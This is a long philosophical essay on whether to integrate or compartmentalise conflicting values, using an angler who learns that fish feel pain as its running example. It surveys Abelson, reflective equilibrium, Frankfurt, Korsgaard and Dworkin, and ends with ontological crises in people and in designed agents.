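# Integrating conflicting values into a coherent whole versus compartmentalising them

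## How a new fact can unsettle a value

People often hold values that are hard to reconcile with each other or with something they have learned about the world. A value is something an agent cares about for its own sake and uses to judge actions and outcomes. The agent may be a person, a church, a company or a machine built to pursue goals. It can revise its values until they agree with one another and with the facts, keep the conflicting parts of its life apart, or acknowledge the conflict and leave it unresolved. Philosophers have defended all three approaches, and psychologists, historians and sociologists have recorded what happens to those who take them. Much of the disagreement is about how long such an arrangement lasts and whether the people living in it would still want it if they saw how it worked.

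It is not obvious that a fact can unsettle a value at all. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* describes a long dispute over what he meant. On the reading that dominated the twentieth century, no conclusion about what is good or right follows from purely factual premises, a thesis that R. M. Hare and others call Hume's Law. Other interpreters give him a narrower point, that nobody could first discover virtue and vice by reasoning alone, without feelings of approval and disapproval. On both readings, a fact can affect what someone values or give them a reason to act only if they already care about something.

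Bertram's (2003) *Cohen on facts and principles* sets out the political philosopher G. A. Cohen's account of this dependence in three premises. First, if a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does. Second, that explanation appeals to a further principle, which a person could still hold if the fact turned out to be false. Third, the chain of further principles soon ends in one that rests on no fact. For example, someone might think it wrong to hook fish for sport because fish feel pain. If asked why the pain matters, they would say something like "it is wrong to make animals suffer needlessly". That principle would still stand if fish felt nothing, but it would not apply to fish.

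A commenter on Bertram's post objected that the deeper principle may only put into words an inference the person was already making, in which case it adds no support of its own, and that the commitments people are surest of need not be the most abstract ones. Bertram replied that Cohen was describing the structure our moral beliefs must have, not how anyone arrives at them. That seems right about Cohen, but the objection still matters to anyone who has just learned an awkward fact. A man who is surer that fishing is harmless fun than he is of any general principle about animals may respond to the new fact by amending the principle and continuing to fish.

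### Four ways a fact can bear on a value

A new fact often corrects only a belief about means. A woman who wants fewer children to die of malaria learns that the charity she supports cannot get its nets to the villages, so she moves her money to another. Her concern for the children does not change. Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that such corrections meet no resistance, because once I see that an action will not bring about the good I wanted, I become indifferent to the action.

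A new fact does not always change what people support. Abelson (1986) recounts a survey in which the great majority of strong supporters of capital punishment gave deterrence as their one fundamental reason. The researchers then asked whether they would still support it if they saw completely clear evidence that it did not deter. Over 90% said they would. The question was hypothetical, but if deterrence had been their real reason, most should have said no. They probably cited a belief about means in place of a value, perhaps retribution, that crime statistics could not undermine.

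In other cases the fact concerns the thing valued, which turns out not to exist or to be different from what the person supposed. Hume gives the example of wanting a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and says that once he is convinced it is not, "my longing ceases". The result is less clear when a widow who has stayed loyal to the memory of a husband she thought devoted finds letters from his second household. She valued the man she took him to be, and the letters do not settle whether she should now value the good years, the man he actually was, or nothing about him or the marriage. In the most extreme cases, which some writers call ontological crises, the agent's new picture of the world does not contain the things its values are about.

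Hume argues in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* that reason can affect conduct in only two ways: it can inform us that a proper object of some passion exists, or it can show us causes and effects, and so the means to what we want. Two other kinds of case are hard to fit into this account.

A new fact can show that two values clash in practice. A councillor cares about clean energy and about the eagles in her valley, and a survey shows that the only workable site for the turbines lies on the birds' flight path. Her values do not contradict each other, since a workable site elsewhere would let her serve both. Hume could fairly say that she has learned something about effects. But his account gives her little help in deciding what to do, because on his view her character and present mood determine which passion prevails. A single value can also produce conflicting demands. The Stanford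 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses the case of Sophie. A guard forces her to choose which of her two children will live and threatens to kill both if she refuses. One precept gives her two obligations, and the guard has made it impossible to meet both.

Lastly, the fact may concern where the value came from. A man who puts loyalty to his firm above almost everything learns that the firm hired consultants to instil that loyalty in its recruits. This fact alone implies nothing about the worth of loyalty. It counts against the value only if he also accepts a principle of Cohen's sort, for instance that one should not keep values which other people planted for their own profit. Even then, the discovery might not move him. Abelson describes experiments in which participants received false feedback about their ability at an unfamiliar task. Even after the experimenters explained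 the deception in full, participants still believed, to a substantial degree, what the feedback had suggested about their ability. The experiments tested beliefs, which are supposed to depend on evidence, rather than values, but it would be odd if values gave way more easily.

### The angler

A man who goes fishing most Saturdays might also think it wrong to make animals suffer needlessly. He has never noticed a conflict because he assumes that fish feel nothing. Then he reads about the biologist Lynne Sneddon's work from the early 2000s, which Resilience's *Researchers are finding evidence that fish feel pain* (2026) summarises. Sneddon injected a weak acid into the lips of rainbow trout. The fish scraped their mouths along the tank, swayed to and fro and did not eat. When she also gave them morphine, most of this behaviour stopped.

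He looks further and finds a review by Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues (2026), in *Fish welfare in a changing world*. Some bony fish have nerve endings that respond to crushing pressure, extreme heat and harmful chemicals much as those of mammals do. Painkillers reduce the reactions of injured fish, and more so at larger doses. Fish learn to fear a light or a sound that predicts a shock, and they will trade off avoiding pain against hunger or the company of other fish. Sceptics object that fish have no equivalent of the mammalian cerebral cortex, but the review notes that all vertebrates have a pallium, the region of the forebrain that corresponds to the cortex. It also cautions that knowledge is limited and that very few of the studies have been repeated across species. The evidence is good but falls short of proof, as it does for most awkward facts that people encounter.

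The angler cares about angling for its own sake and about animals, and the two values now clash over trout. Rey Planellas and colleagues point out that findings about fish welfare can't settle how to treat fish without an ethical principle. The angler already has one, but much depends on its last word. Every school of ethics the review considers gives people who depend on fish for survival or a livelihood a stronger claim to harm them than people who fish for recreation. He could try to argue that he needs his Saturday fishing. Many people think angling lacks a moral justification, while others regard it as a legitimate way of engaging with wild nature.

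### His options, and Abelson's list

Robert Abelson, the psychologist who reported the capital punishment survey, had listed the ways out of such a position much earlier, in *Modes of resolution of belief dilemmas* (Abelson, 1959). *Balancing Belief* (Borders, 2008), a sociology thesis that applies the list to churchgoers in West Virginia, explains how it works. Abelson considered pairs of things, each of which a person likes or dislikes, and the relation between them. The relation is associative if one thing produces, helps or includes the other, and dissociative if one hinders the other or is incompatible with it. A liked thing or an associative relation counts as +1, and a disliked thing or a dissociative relation counts as −1. The pair is balanced if the three numbers multiply to +1 and imbalanced if they multiply to −1. A dieter who loves dessert has (+1) × (+1) × (−1) = −1. The angler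 likes angling, dislikes needless suffering and now believes that angling produces it, so he has (+1) × (−1) × (+1) = −1. Changing any one of the three signs would balance the pair.

The easiest sign for the angler to change is that of the relation, which he does by denying the fact, as some anglers have done. In South Africa in the 1960s, when animal-rights groups were campaigning against the sport, the ichthyologist and keen angler J. L. B. Smith attributed public interest in fish pain to "a queer antagonism directed against anglers", a remark quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Great Fish Pain Debate*. Abelson's category of denial also covers reversing one's feeling about either of the two things, as when the dieter declares that he never really liked desserts. So an angler who refuses to believe the evidence and an angler who believes it and comes to dislike his sport both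 count as deniers. Borders helpfully splits the category into denial of the relation and denial of the element, but this still groups sour grapes with a real change of heart, because the scheme classifies responses only by how they remove the imbalance, not by whether the person had good grounds for the change.

Instead of changing a sign, he can add supporting reasons, which Abelson called bolstering. He might say that his licence fee pays for cleaning the river, the fresh air keeps his blood pressure down, and his brother would be hurt if he stopped coming. These reasons may all be true, but the imbalance remains. The supporters of capital punishment show how little such reasons may affect the view they are meant to support.

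Or he can revise what he values, and Abelson's two remaining modes describe ways to do this. In differentiation, a person splits one of the conflicting things into two parts, keeps the part that causes no trouble and turns against the other. The angler might go on catching fish that he kills quickly and eats, but stop playing fish to exhaustion just to photograph and release them. A somewhat similar attitude appears in *Debating Fish Pain*, in Issues in Science and Technology, where a researcher who led the writing of a code of practice for recreational fishing denies holding that fish feel no pain and describes work on how anglers can reduce their impact on fish welfare. In transcendence, the person combines both things into something larger that gives each a place. The dieter thinks about good eating habits, which serve his health, instead of diets and desserts. The angler might come to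 see both his fishing and his concern for animals as parts of looking after a living river, a view close to the environmental ethics that puts natural biodiversity first.

Abelson presumed, but had not shown, that people try denial first, then bolstering, then a more carefully reasoned denial, and only then differentiation and transcendence. Differentiation takes intelligence and flexibility, and strong feelings about a thing make it hard to split. Transcendence requires a larger scheme of ideas that is already compelling. The pressure that starts this process is close to what Festinger (1957) called cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that do not fit together.

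None of the four modes describes a man who signs petitions against battery cages during the week, fishes on Saturday, and does not think about the trout while he is fishing. He has changed no sign, and the two things just do not come to mind together. Differentiation may look similar, but it would divide the concept of angling, and he has only kept his petitions and his fishing to different days. The four modes also leave out someone who sees the conflict but does not resolve it. Borders added a category for this, "no resolution offered", with two standard answers: that the dilemma is unresolved for the respondent, and that it is no dilemma for him. The second answer is hard to interpret because it could come from someone whose values do not conflict, or from someone who has separated them so well that he no longer notices the conflict.

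### Integration, compartmentalisation and open conflict

Integration is revising one's values, in content, scope or ranking, until they fit one another and the facts one accepts. The angler changes the content of his values if he stops caring about angling, their scope if he comes to value angling only for fish he will eat, and their ranking if he puts one concern above the other. Denying the fact is not integration, because he has not accepted it, and neither is bolstering, because he has revised nothing. The outcome need not be kind. An angler who thinks it over and concludes that the pain of fish matters, but less than his sport, has integrated his values as fully as one who gives up angling.

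Compartmentalisation is keeping conflicting beliefs or values active in different settings, so that they seldom guide the same decision. Each must stay active somewhere, because a value that no longer guides anything is one the person has dropped. Open conflict is keeping two conflicting values in mind together, without separating them or ranking them permanently. An angler in open conflict still has to decide each Saturday whether to go fishing. He may go one week and stay at home the next, and neither decision settles which value comes first.

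Compartmentalisation can look like hypocrisy, weakness of will or self-deception. Suppose a child asks an angler who says he cares about animal welfare whether the hook hurts the fish. If he is a hypocrite, he doesn't hold the value and talks about it only to be well thought of, so the question bothers him only if somebody is listening. If he is weak-willed, he will say that it does hurt and that he ought to be at home, because he is knowingly acting against his own judgement. If he is deceiving himself, he will say no, having talked himself out of evidence he would accept on any other subject. If he is compartmentalising, he sincerely holds the value and believes the evidence, and would have said so at home, but it had not crossed his mind while fishing until the child asked. These conditions shade into one another, and a man who has to work at not thinking about the fish is on his way to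 deceiving himself.

A rule can openly apply only in some settings without compartmentalising a person's values. A referee who supports one of the two clubs sets that loyalty aside during the match, and he can explain why to anyone, on or off the pitch. In *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1999) begins with an imagined character, J, whose society assigns definite responsibilities to each role and clearly separates each sphere of activity from the rest. As long as J can explain why the boundaries are where they are, and gives the same explanation in every sphere, his rules are limited in scope and do not conflict. The same boundaries compartmentalise his values once they serve to stop a question from coming up.

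### Three tests of stability

A way of handling conflicting values can be persistent without being robust. It is persistent if it lasts when nothing new disturbs it, and robust if it survives new facts, shocks or a change of setting. The angler who compartmentalises may keep up his divided week for thirty years if nothing disturbs it, while one who integrated his values and gave up fishing in November may be back on the river by April just because the weather has improved. But the divided week is not robust if it ends once his daughter is old enough to come along and ask questions. An angler who lives with the conflict openly is less likely to be unsettled by her questions, because he has already faced what they raise, though he may find the conflict tiring to sustain through many quiet Saturdays.

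Endorsement requires that the agent still approve of the arrangement after seeing clearly how it works. Many bad habits pass the other two tests and fail this one. Endorsement is also the hardest of the three to test when values are compartmentalised. Asking the angler whether he approves of keeping his concern for the trout out of his Saturday fishing points out to him that he does so, which makes him consider the two values together.

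## The case for making one's values a coherent whole

An angler who has just been made to consider his concern for trout alongside his love of fishing could go back to keeping the two apart. Integrationists think he should keep working to reconcile them, though few expect him ever to finish. Zillmer (2008), in *The Unity of Identity*, treats unity as an ideal that people approach by degrees. We can call someone unified in the way we call a cyclist fast, without supposing that nobody could be faster. A woman committed to both eating organic food and being frugal falls short of the ideal because the two commitments conflict whenever she shops.

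### Reflective equilibrium, narrow and wide

The usual method for bringing values into agreement is reflective equilibrium. The American political philosopher John Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels developed it. In 1955 Nelson Goodman had described much the same procedure for logic, in which we give up a rule of inference if it licenses inferences we cannot accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Daniels explains in his version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* that in ethics a person moves back and forth between judgements about particular cases, principles that cover them and wider theories that bear on both, and may revise any of them. The beliefs must be consistent, and some must also support or explain others.

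According to the entry that has since replaced Daniels's, also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls starts only from considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. The angler's belief that his Saturdays are harmless does badly on this test, because until recently he did not know the facts, and he could lose his hobby. The philosopher David Lewis was more permissive. He held that all our intuitions are simply opinions and that we should try to bring them all into balance. Suppose the angler follows Lewis and includes the belief, while remembering that he has a motive for holding it.

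The angler begins with the judgements he is sure of: battery cages are wrong, bullfighting is wrong however skilled the matador, a vet may hurt a dog to set its leg, and a hungry family may catch fish. The principle that it is wrong to make animals suffer needlessly fits all of these. It also fitted his own fishing until he read about Sneddon's trout. Now he has to decide whether sport counts as a need. If it does, the matador can claim the same need, which the angler will not accept. So he withdraws his approval of catching fish just to photograph and release them, and restates his principle more exactly, as a rule that nobody should make an animal suffer merely for amusement.

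Comparing cases in this way can lead people to unexpected conclusions. Daniels's example is the rationing of medical care by age. Many people first think that age is as irrelevant as race. Then they notice that everyone ages but nobody changes race, so a rule that treats the old and the young differently need not leave one person worse off than another if it is applied over whole lives. Some come to think that rationing by age might be acceptable in some conditions, though rationing by race never would be.

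The angler could instead decide that his principle was only ever about mammals and birds. His views on cages, bulls and dogs would stand, his fishing would again be blameless, and he would have changed less. Both solutions are narrow reflective equilibria, in which principles match a person's initial judgements after minor corrections, and the narrow method favours neither. Rawls compared this kind of exercise to working out the grammar behind someone's speech. But unlike a linguist who has found a speaker's grammar, the angler still needs to ask whether he ought to have a different principle.

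In wide reflective equilibrium, the angler also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant science and moral theory. He has to ask what is special about mammals and birds. If the answer is that they can suffer, the evidence about trout counts against him. The answer can't be that they have a mammalian cortex, because birds don't have one. He might insist that pain in fish is a different sort of thing, but Daniels requires a background theory to draw on something other than the judgements it is supposed to support, so the angler needs grounds for this theory beyond his conviction that fishing is innocent.

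The restriction to mammals and birds now looks hard to defend, but wide equilibrium need not lead him to give up fishing. A utilitarian might tell him to count his own pleasure and his brother's alongside the pain of the fish. He might be persuaded that the health of wild populations matters more than the pain of individual animals. Or he might find a simpler principle that has his old values as special cases, which the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematisation. Rawls allowed that a person's sense of justice could change radically, and the philosopher Michael DePaul compares the most drastic revisions to being converted by reading Marx or Nietzsche.

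Daniels grants that an equilibrium may not be stable, since new considerations can always upset it. A wide equilibrium should be more robust than a narrow one in one respect, because someone who has already argued with biologists and utilitarians will meet fewer surprises. But it also rests on more beliefs, and Harman and Kulkarni, writing about inductive reasoning, object that a change in some beliefs can set off large changes in the whole equilibrium. A new finding about the fish brain could force the angler to start again if he had reasoned his way to a wide equilibrium, but it would not trouble a man who had only followed a simple rule about mammals and birds.

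### Ranking, giving up and specifying

The quickest way to integrate two values is to rank them. The angler puts the welfare of fish above his sport, and whenever they conflict he knows what to do. But a strict ranking is crude, because it would require him to give up a whole season on the river to spare one minnow a moment's discomfort. If he instead lets a large enough pleasure outweigh a small enough pain, he has to weigh the two each time they conflict.

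He could instead give up one of the values. That would end the conflict for good if it worked, but people cannot usually stop caring about something by deciding to. He could still miss the river for years after selling his rods.

Henry Richardson proposed a third operation in a 1990 article, *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems*. Specifying a norm means narrowing it by saying when, how and for whom it holds. For someone who fishes, "Do not make animals suffer needlessly" might become "take only fish you will eat, and kill them at once", and his love of angling might become a love of fishing for the table. He can then follow both norms on the same morning. This is a more disciplined version of what Abelson called differentiation, because the added condition has to bear on the point of the original norm. Adding "except on Saturdays" would also remove the conflict,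 but it fails this test because a trout suffers just as much on a Saturday. A man who keeps his petitions and his fishing to different days is following that kind of exception without having stated it.

Richardson wanted specification to replace two ways of reaching a verdict, deducing it from a general rule and balancing norms against each other case by case. Defenders of balancing reply that specification produces a great many detailed rules and that balancing shows the reasoning more openly. Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, presents specification as an attempt to keep a stable connection between the foundations of an ethical theory and its use in particular cases. But there are always several ways to narrow a norm. The angler could have narrowed his concern for animals to exclude fish. To choose between specifications, he has to see which fits best with everything else he believes,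 so he still relies on reflective equilibrium and faces any problems it has.

### Prejudices and rival equilibria

The utilitarians Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare thought that this procedure only makes a person's prejudices consistent. If someone's starting judgements merely reflect their upbringing, they gain nothing by making them consistent, because coherent judgements can still be false. Kelly and McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgement is that killing at random is morally required, and Rawls's conditions do not exclude that judgement.

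Defenders reply that the filtering should happen during reflection, when all the relevant theories are on the table, and that a few people will reach monstrous conclusions by any method, just as a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism can follow scientific procedure and still produce bad findings. Daniels adds that Brandt's own method has the same problem. Brandt wanted people to test their desires against facts and logic, then choose moral principles based on the desires that survived. But the society that shaped their moral judgements also shaped their desires. This is a fair answer to Brandt, but it shows only that nobody has an unbiased starting point, not how agreement between beliefs could give them a credibility that none of them had separately. Defenders probably have to say that some judgements, such as that it is wrong to torture a dog for fun, deserve some trust before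 anyone checks what else they fit with.

There is also experimental evidence of bias. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of moral problems swayed the judgements of professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. The standard reply is that psychology is one of the background theories, so anyone who learns of such a bias can correct for it. This seems too optimistic, because the angler can know that order matters without knowing which of his judgements it has affected, or in which direction. He could still consider the cases in a different order, or ask somebody with no interest in fishing to go through them with him.

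A vegetarian and a trout guide could each follow Rawls's method carefully and without bias, yet reach opposite views about angling. T. M. Scanlon, who has defended the method at length, suggests that they return to each stage where they diverged and ask whose decision looks better. If neither can fault the other, both views may be equally justified, which Scanlon regards as pluralism and not relativism. Rawls later came to expect less agreement. He accepted that free people who reason well will still hold different moral and religious outlooks, because the questions are complex and people's experience varies.

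One person may also be able to reach more than one equilibrium. Rawls conceded this, and also that the course of reflection may affect where someone ends up. He set the matter aside because he was doing a kind of psychology and not assuming objective moral truths. Someone who cares about endorsement will find that harder to do. If the angler discovers that he would still be fishing had he read the utilitarian before the biologist, he may well wonder why he should stand by the result. A defender can tell him to include that discovery in his reflection and see what survives. Critics such as Peter Singer complain that a method that absorbs every objection in this way is close to vacuous. Scanlon largely agrees, but points out that the method does forbid declaring a class of judgements beyond revision in advance, or rejecting a class of considered judgements before examining it.

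### Frankfurt on the divided will

Harry Frankfurt argues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* describes it, that people want things and also want some of their desires, and not others, to move them to act. What someone really wants depends on which desires he identifies with at this higher level. If he identifies with two opposing desires, there is not yet an answer to what he really wants, and whatever he then does, he acts against a part of himself that he has not disowned. So anyone who wants to act on a will of his own has reason to become wholehearted, which means resolving such conflicts at the highest level at which they arise.

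Suppose the angler wants to remain the fisherman his father taught him to be, but also wants to be someone who does not hurt animals for fun. On Frankfurt's view, he will not learn which he wants more by searching his feelings, because that is not yet settled. He has to make up his mind, and "the decision determines what the person really wants".

A person can be wholehearted and still feel the desire they have rejected. Zillmer imagines a woman who wants to marry Jorge, who is shorter than she is, but feels an aversion to shorter men. She attributes the aversion to ideas about feminine submission that she rejects. It still bothers her, but she is not divided about the marriage. This helps answer the common objection that fully integrated people could never feel real temptation and so could never show strength of character by resisting it. An angler who has wholeheartedly given up fishing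 may still feel a very strong pull to fish on the first mild Saturday in April, even though he has disowned that wish.

It is less clear that a decision can resolve the angler's inner division, as Frankfurt needs it to. If his higher desires conflict, he can appeal to desires higher still, but those may conflict too, and at some point he has to choose. A choice made while he is divided might only let one side of him prevail for a while, as many New Year's resolutions do. Frankfurt also assumes that being unsettled is a defect to correct, whereas Cheshire Calhoun argues that resolving every conflict can mean withdrawing from parts of life that rightly matter to us.

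The argument also has trouble with someone who compartmentalises. He signs his petitions on Wednesday and fishes on Saturday, both wholeheartedly, and doesn't feel torn at either time. Frankfurt's best reply is that identifying with a desire involves knowing one's desires and not deceiving oneself about them, so a man who has never compared his Wednesday desires with his Saturday ones has not properly identified with either. But this reply depends largely on self-knowledge, and someone could know about the division in his week and decide that he wanted it.

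### Korsgaard on acting as one person

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the tradition of Kant, makes a bolder claim. Frankfurt gives people a reason to want unity, and she argues that without it they would not be agents at all. Her argument, in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999), and later work, runs roughly as follows:

- An action is something a person does, and differs from something that a force working in the person brings about.
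- It must therefore come from the person as a whole, and not just from whichever desire happens to be strongest.
- A collection of desires makes up a whole only if the person has a principle for choosing among them, much as a city can act only because it has a constitution.
- So anyone who acts already relies on being unified, and to the extent that she is not unified she fails to act.

Korsgaard's case for unity is practical and does not assume a single underlying soul. Derek Parfit had argued that no deep fact makes a person today identical with the one who will occupy the same body in twenty years. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard supposes that he may be right and replies that people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent. The angler, for example, has only one body and cannot be both at the river and at home on Saturday morning.

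This requires him only to do one thing at a time, which someone who follows different values on different days can do. Korsgaard argues that the unity must also extend over time, and illustrates this with a case from Parfit. A young Russian nobleman will one day inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He expects to grow selfish with age, so he makes his wife promise to hold him to the gift even if he protests. In Korsgaard's view, he is treating his older self as a stranger he has to outwit. She thinks he should instead base his plan on a principle that does not depend on his present enthusiasm, and trust his later self to see its force. Because such a principle would have to hold for any rational being who considered it, she concludes that a unified person will also be morally good.

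This is odd as advice about robustness, because the wife's promise may well get the land to the peasants when the nobleman's principles would not. Korsgaard would say that in that case his wife is acting and he is not, which is true but may not matter much to the peasants. She also accepts that people with conflicting values do things, and says they fall short of agency to the extent that they are divided. But then a person might be unified enough to count as an agent for every ordinary purpose and still keep several values that do not fit together.

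The best-known objection comes from Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*. Even if Korsgaard is right about what agency involves, someone could answer that he will be a "shmagent" instead, a being very like an agent who does things and gets what he wants, but has no interest in constituting himself as a unity. The rules of chess determine how a player may move the bishop, but they do not give anyone a reason to play chess rather than a similar game. Likewise, Enoch argues, facts about what agency is cannot by themselves give anyone a reason to be an agent.

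Korsgaard's defenders usually answer that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable, because anyone who asks whether he has reason to be an agent is already deliberating about what to do. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if nobody had a further reason to be an agent. Both replies may succeed against someone who claims to stand outside agency altogether, but neither shows that the agency nobody can escape is the demanding kind Korsgaard describes, with principles one's future self must endorse. The angler has to decide what to do on Saturday, but he may not have to live by a single constitution. A separate argument for consistency does not depend on any view about what agency is. It holds that traders could exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences, in what economists call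 a money pump.

### Dworkin on values that support one another

While Frankfurt and Korsgaard start from the person who has the values, the legal and political philosopher Ronald Dworkin started from the values themselves. He argued in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) that genuine values cannot conflict. Hurka (2011), in *Ronald Dworkin, Justice for Hedgehogs*, traces this to a claim about moral truth. Dworkin held that no moral judgement is "barely" true. The case for any true moral judgement consists of other moral judgements, which need support in their turn. We therefore have to work out what liberty requires by finding the account of it that fits best with our accounts of equality, democracy and other values. In a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2011), Dworkin compared this to solving simultaneous equations.

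When two values seem to clash, then, we have probably misread at least one of them. Winter (2015), in *Justice for Hedgehogs, Conceptual Authenticity for Foxes*, describes Dworkin's method for resolving the clash. We look for a reinterpretation of one of the values that removes the clash, and adopt it if it still fits what we were already committed to in caring about that value. For example, taxing people to pay for health care seems to set equality against liberty. But if liberty is the freedom to do as you like while respecting other people's moral rights, and everyone has a right to basic care, then the tax does not restrict liberty.

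The angler might reason in the same way that he valued fishing for patience, knowledge of the river and his brother's company, none of which requires catching fish. If so, he loses nothing by giving up the sport, but if he loved the moment when the line goes tight, his reasoning leaves out what he valued. Dworkin would probably not count the angler's sport as a value, since he reserved the word for things whose neglect wrongs somebody, and he allowed that other things we want may conflict. But he also held that living well and treating others rightly support each other, so he could not entirely ignore the place of fishing in a good life.

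He knew that critics would compare him to Procrustes, who stretched or cut his guests to fit the bed, and he invited them to judge his accounts of each value for themselves. Winter tests how far such reinterpretation can go. We could reconcile security with civil liberties by defining security as safety from all violence except terrorist attacks that only a breach of civil liberties would prevent, but nobody would recognise this as the security they had wanted.

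Winter then describes an egalitarian society, run on Dworkin's own principles, in which an epidemic breaks out. A known group of people have the talent to treat the disease and could curb it if they all practised medicine, but the state cannot persuade them to. Equality, as Dworkin understood it, requires care for the sick. Forcing the talented to provide it would restrict their liberty, and the conflict here is not about taxation. Dworkin could reply that nobody has a right to withhold such a skill in an epidemic, but it is doubtful that people who care about liberty would agree that conscripting doctors involves no loss of it. Knight, in *Justice for Foxes*, offers a simpler case, in which one distribution gives everyone the same amount and another gives a larger total but unequal shares. Equality seems to favour the first and utility the second, and Knight finds nothing in Dworkin that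 would justify revising our ordinary ideas of either.

Hurka argues against the claim about moral truth. If a particular experience is good, something must make it good, such as its being pleasant. But there may be no further explanation of why pleasure in general is good, and moral theorists mostly argue about general claims of this kind. If some principles can be true without further support, nothing guarantees that they will never conflict.

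Winter treats Dworkin's claim that values are consistent as a hypothesis to test case by case, so one genuine conflict would refute it. Even then, trying to reinterpret one's values before sacrificing any of them would still be worthwhile, because it takes little effort and sometimes works. Dworkin claimed less for the result than his critics sometimes suggest. He told his audience at the Carnegie Council that integrating our convictions makes us responsible for them but doesn't necessarily make them true, and that two responsible people may end up with different, perfectly integrated views.

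### Effective agents and a car salesman

Alfred Archer, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the weaker claim that self-integrated people tend to be better and more effective moral agents, whether or not self-integration is the same as the virtue of integrity. Most people sometimes find that what they want for themselves conflicts with what they think is right. Someone who has brought the two closer together is tempted less often, and so is more likely to do what she believes she should.

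Archer's example of failure is Lydgate, the young doctor in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. Lydgate wants to treat patients well, to make discoveries and to live in the style he thinks he is due. He goes into debt buying expensive furniture and takes a loan from the banker Bulstrode. When a patient dies in suspicious circumstances in Bulstrode's house, Lydgate asks no questions. If he had considered his ambitions together, he might have seen that he could not afford all of them. Archer also cites a study of 25 winners of national awards for volunteering, who were more likely than a comparison group to have joined their personal ambitions to their moral convictions. That fits his claim, although the integration may have resulted from years of satisfying and admired work rather than led to it. The study is also weak evidence of what integration does for anyone else, because the award winners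 were picked for their good works.

The encyclopedia's entry describes a used-car salesman who is wholeheartedly dedicated to making as much money as he can from his cars and lies whenever a lie will close the deal. He may be perfectly integrated in Frankfurt's sense, since Frankfurt's account concerns how a person relates to his desires and puts almost no limit on what they are. Archer accepts that integration can make people with bad values worse, and limits his claim to morally decent people. Korsgaard would deny that the salesman is fully unified, because not every rational being could endorse his principle, but this reply depends on the most disputed step in her argument.

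Dworkin would presumably answer as he did about a Medici prince who gains cultivation and pleasure by murder and betrayal. He allowed that such a prince may have a good life, but denied that the prince lives well, because living well includes acting morally. Hurka objects that this assumes what Dworkin needed to prove. Someone who agrees with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick that self-interest and morality are separate standards will say that the prince chose well by one and badly by the other.

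Wide reflective equilibrium is more likely to reform the salesman than any of these arguments. He would be furious if his dentist lied to him about a tooth, and once he compares the cases, he may find it hard to explain why his customers should accept the same treatment. But he could also decide that everyone, including dentists, is entitled to lie for money, and that he has only himself to blame if he is taken in. His judgements would then be as coherent as anyone's. A colleague who hates lying but does it anyway for the commission is much less integrated, yet he will sometimes tell a customer about a faulty gearbox and lose the sale.

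## Carrying a value over when the picture of the world changes

The salesman and the angler know that the customers and trout they care about exist. Their difficulty is deciding how much each should count. Integration is harder for someone who no longer believes that the thing she valued exists.

Suppose a woman's whole community tries to keep the ghosts of its ancestors happy (an example adapted from Demski (2021), *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*). She tells the truth, works hard and looks after her brothers, and when her children ask why, she says their great-grandparents are watching. Then she stops believing that the dead still exist, which puts her in an ontological crisis.

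She has lost more than a worry about making the ghosts unhappy, because she justified almost everything else she cared about by the need to please them. If pleasing them had been a small, separate concern, like putting out food for a hedgehog that turns out to have moved away, she would have lost only the worry, since ghosts that don't exist can't be unhappy.

She also can't settle for feeling that the ancestors are pleased. Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that people mostly value things they infer rather than observe directly, and that they want those things to be true, not just to seem true. Someone who wants strangers to be happy, including those he will never meet, wants more than for them to smile. A person can therefore care about the real condition of something that doesn't exist. Wentworth thinks it makes no sense to ask whether such a value is "actually" satisfied.

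### What she might do with the ancestors

Demski lists three reactions, and there is at least one more:

- She drops the explanation and keeps the conduct. Lying is still wrong and her brothers still need her, but she no longer has a reason to give.
- She drops everything she used to explain by the ancestors. She still enjoys food, beauty and dancing, provided the dancing isn't part of a ceremony, and stops caring much about truth, hard work or family.
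- She sorts through her values, keeping those she would have come to hold anyway and giving up those that the belief in ghosts had distorted.
- She keeps the ancestors as an imaginary standard, and does what they would have wanted if they were still there to want it.

If she takes any course but the second, she will go on treating her brothers decently. The other courses differ when one brother wants to sell the field with the family graves in it. The imaginary ancestors would forbid the sale. If she has only kept her old conduct, she will probably forbid it too, though she could not tell him why. If she is sorting, she has to ask whether she would have cared about the field if she had never believed in the ghosts, and she may have no way to find out.

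Someone who knew her well might predict how she will react, but Demski argues that she would not now trust that reaction to be a good one. She would first want to think about what counts as good reasoning in a world without ghosts. This also makes it hard to test her new values by whether she would endorse them, because the values she would use to judge them are themselves in doubt.

### De Blanc's map between two models

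De Blanc (2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, while seeking a definite procedure that a designed agent could follow. Such an agent has a utility function, which gives a number to each state of the world in its model. De Blanc imagines an agent whose job is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the designers replace the classical physics in the agent's model with quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the utility function has nothing to apply to.

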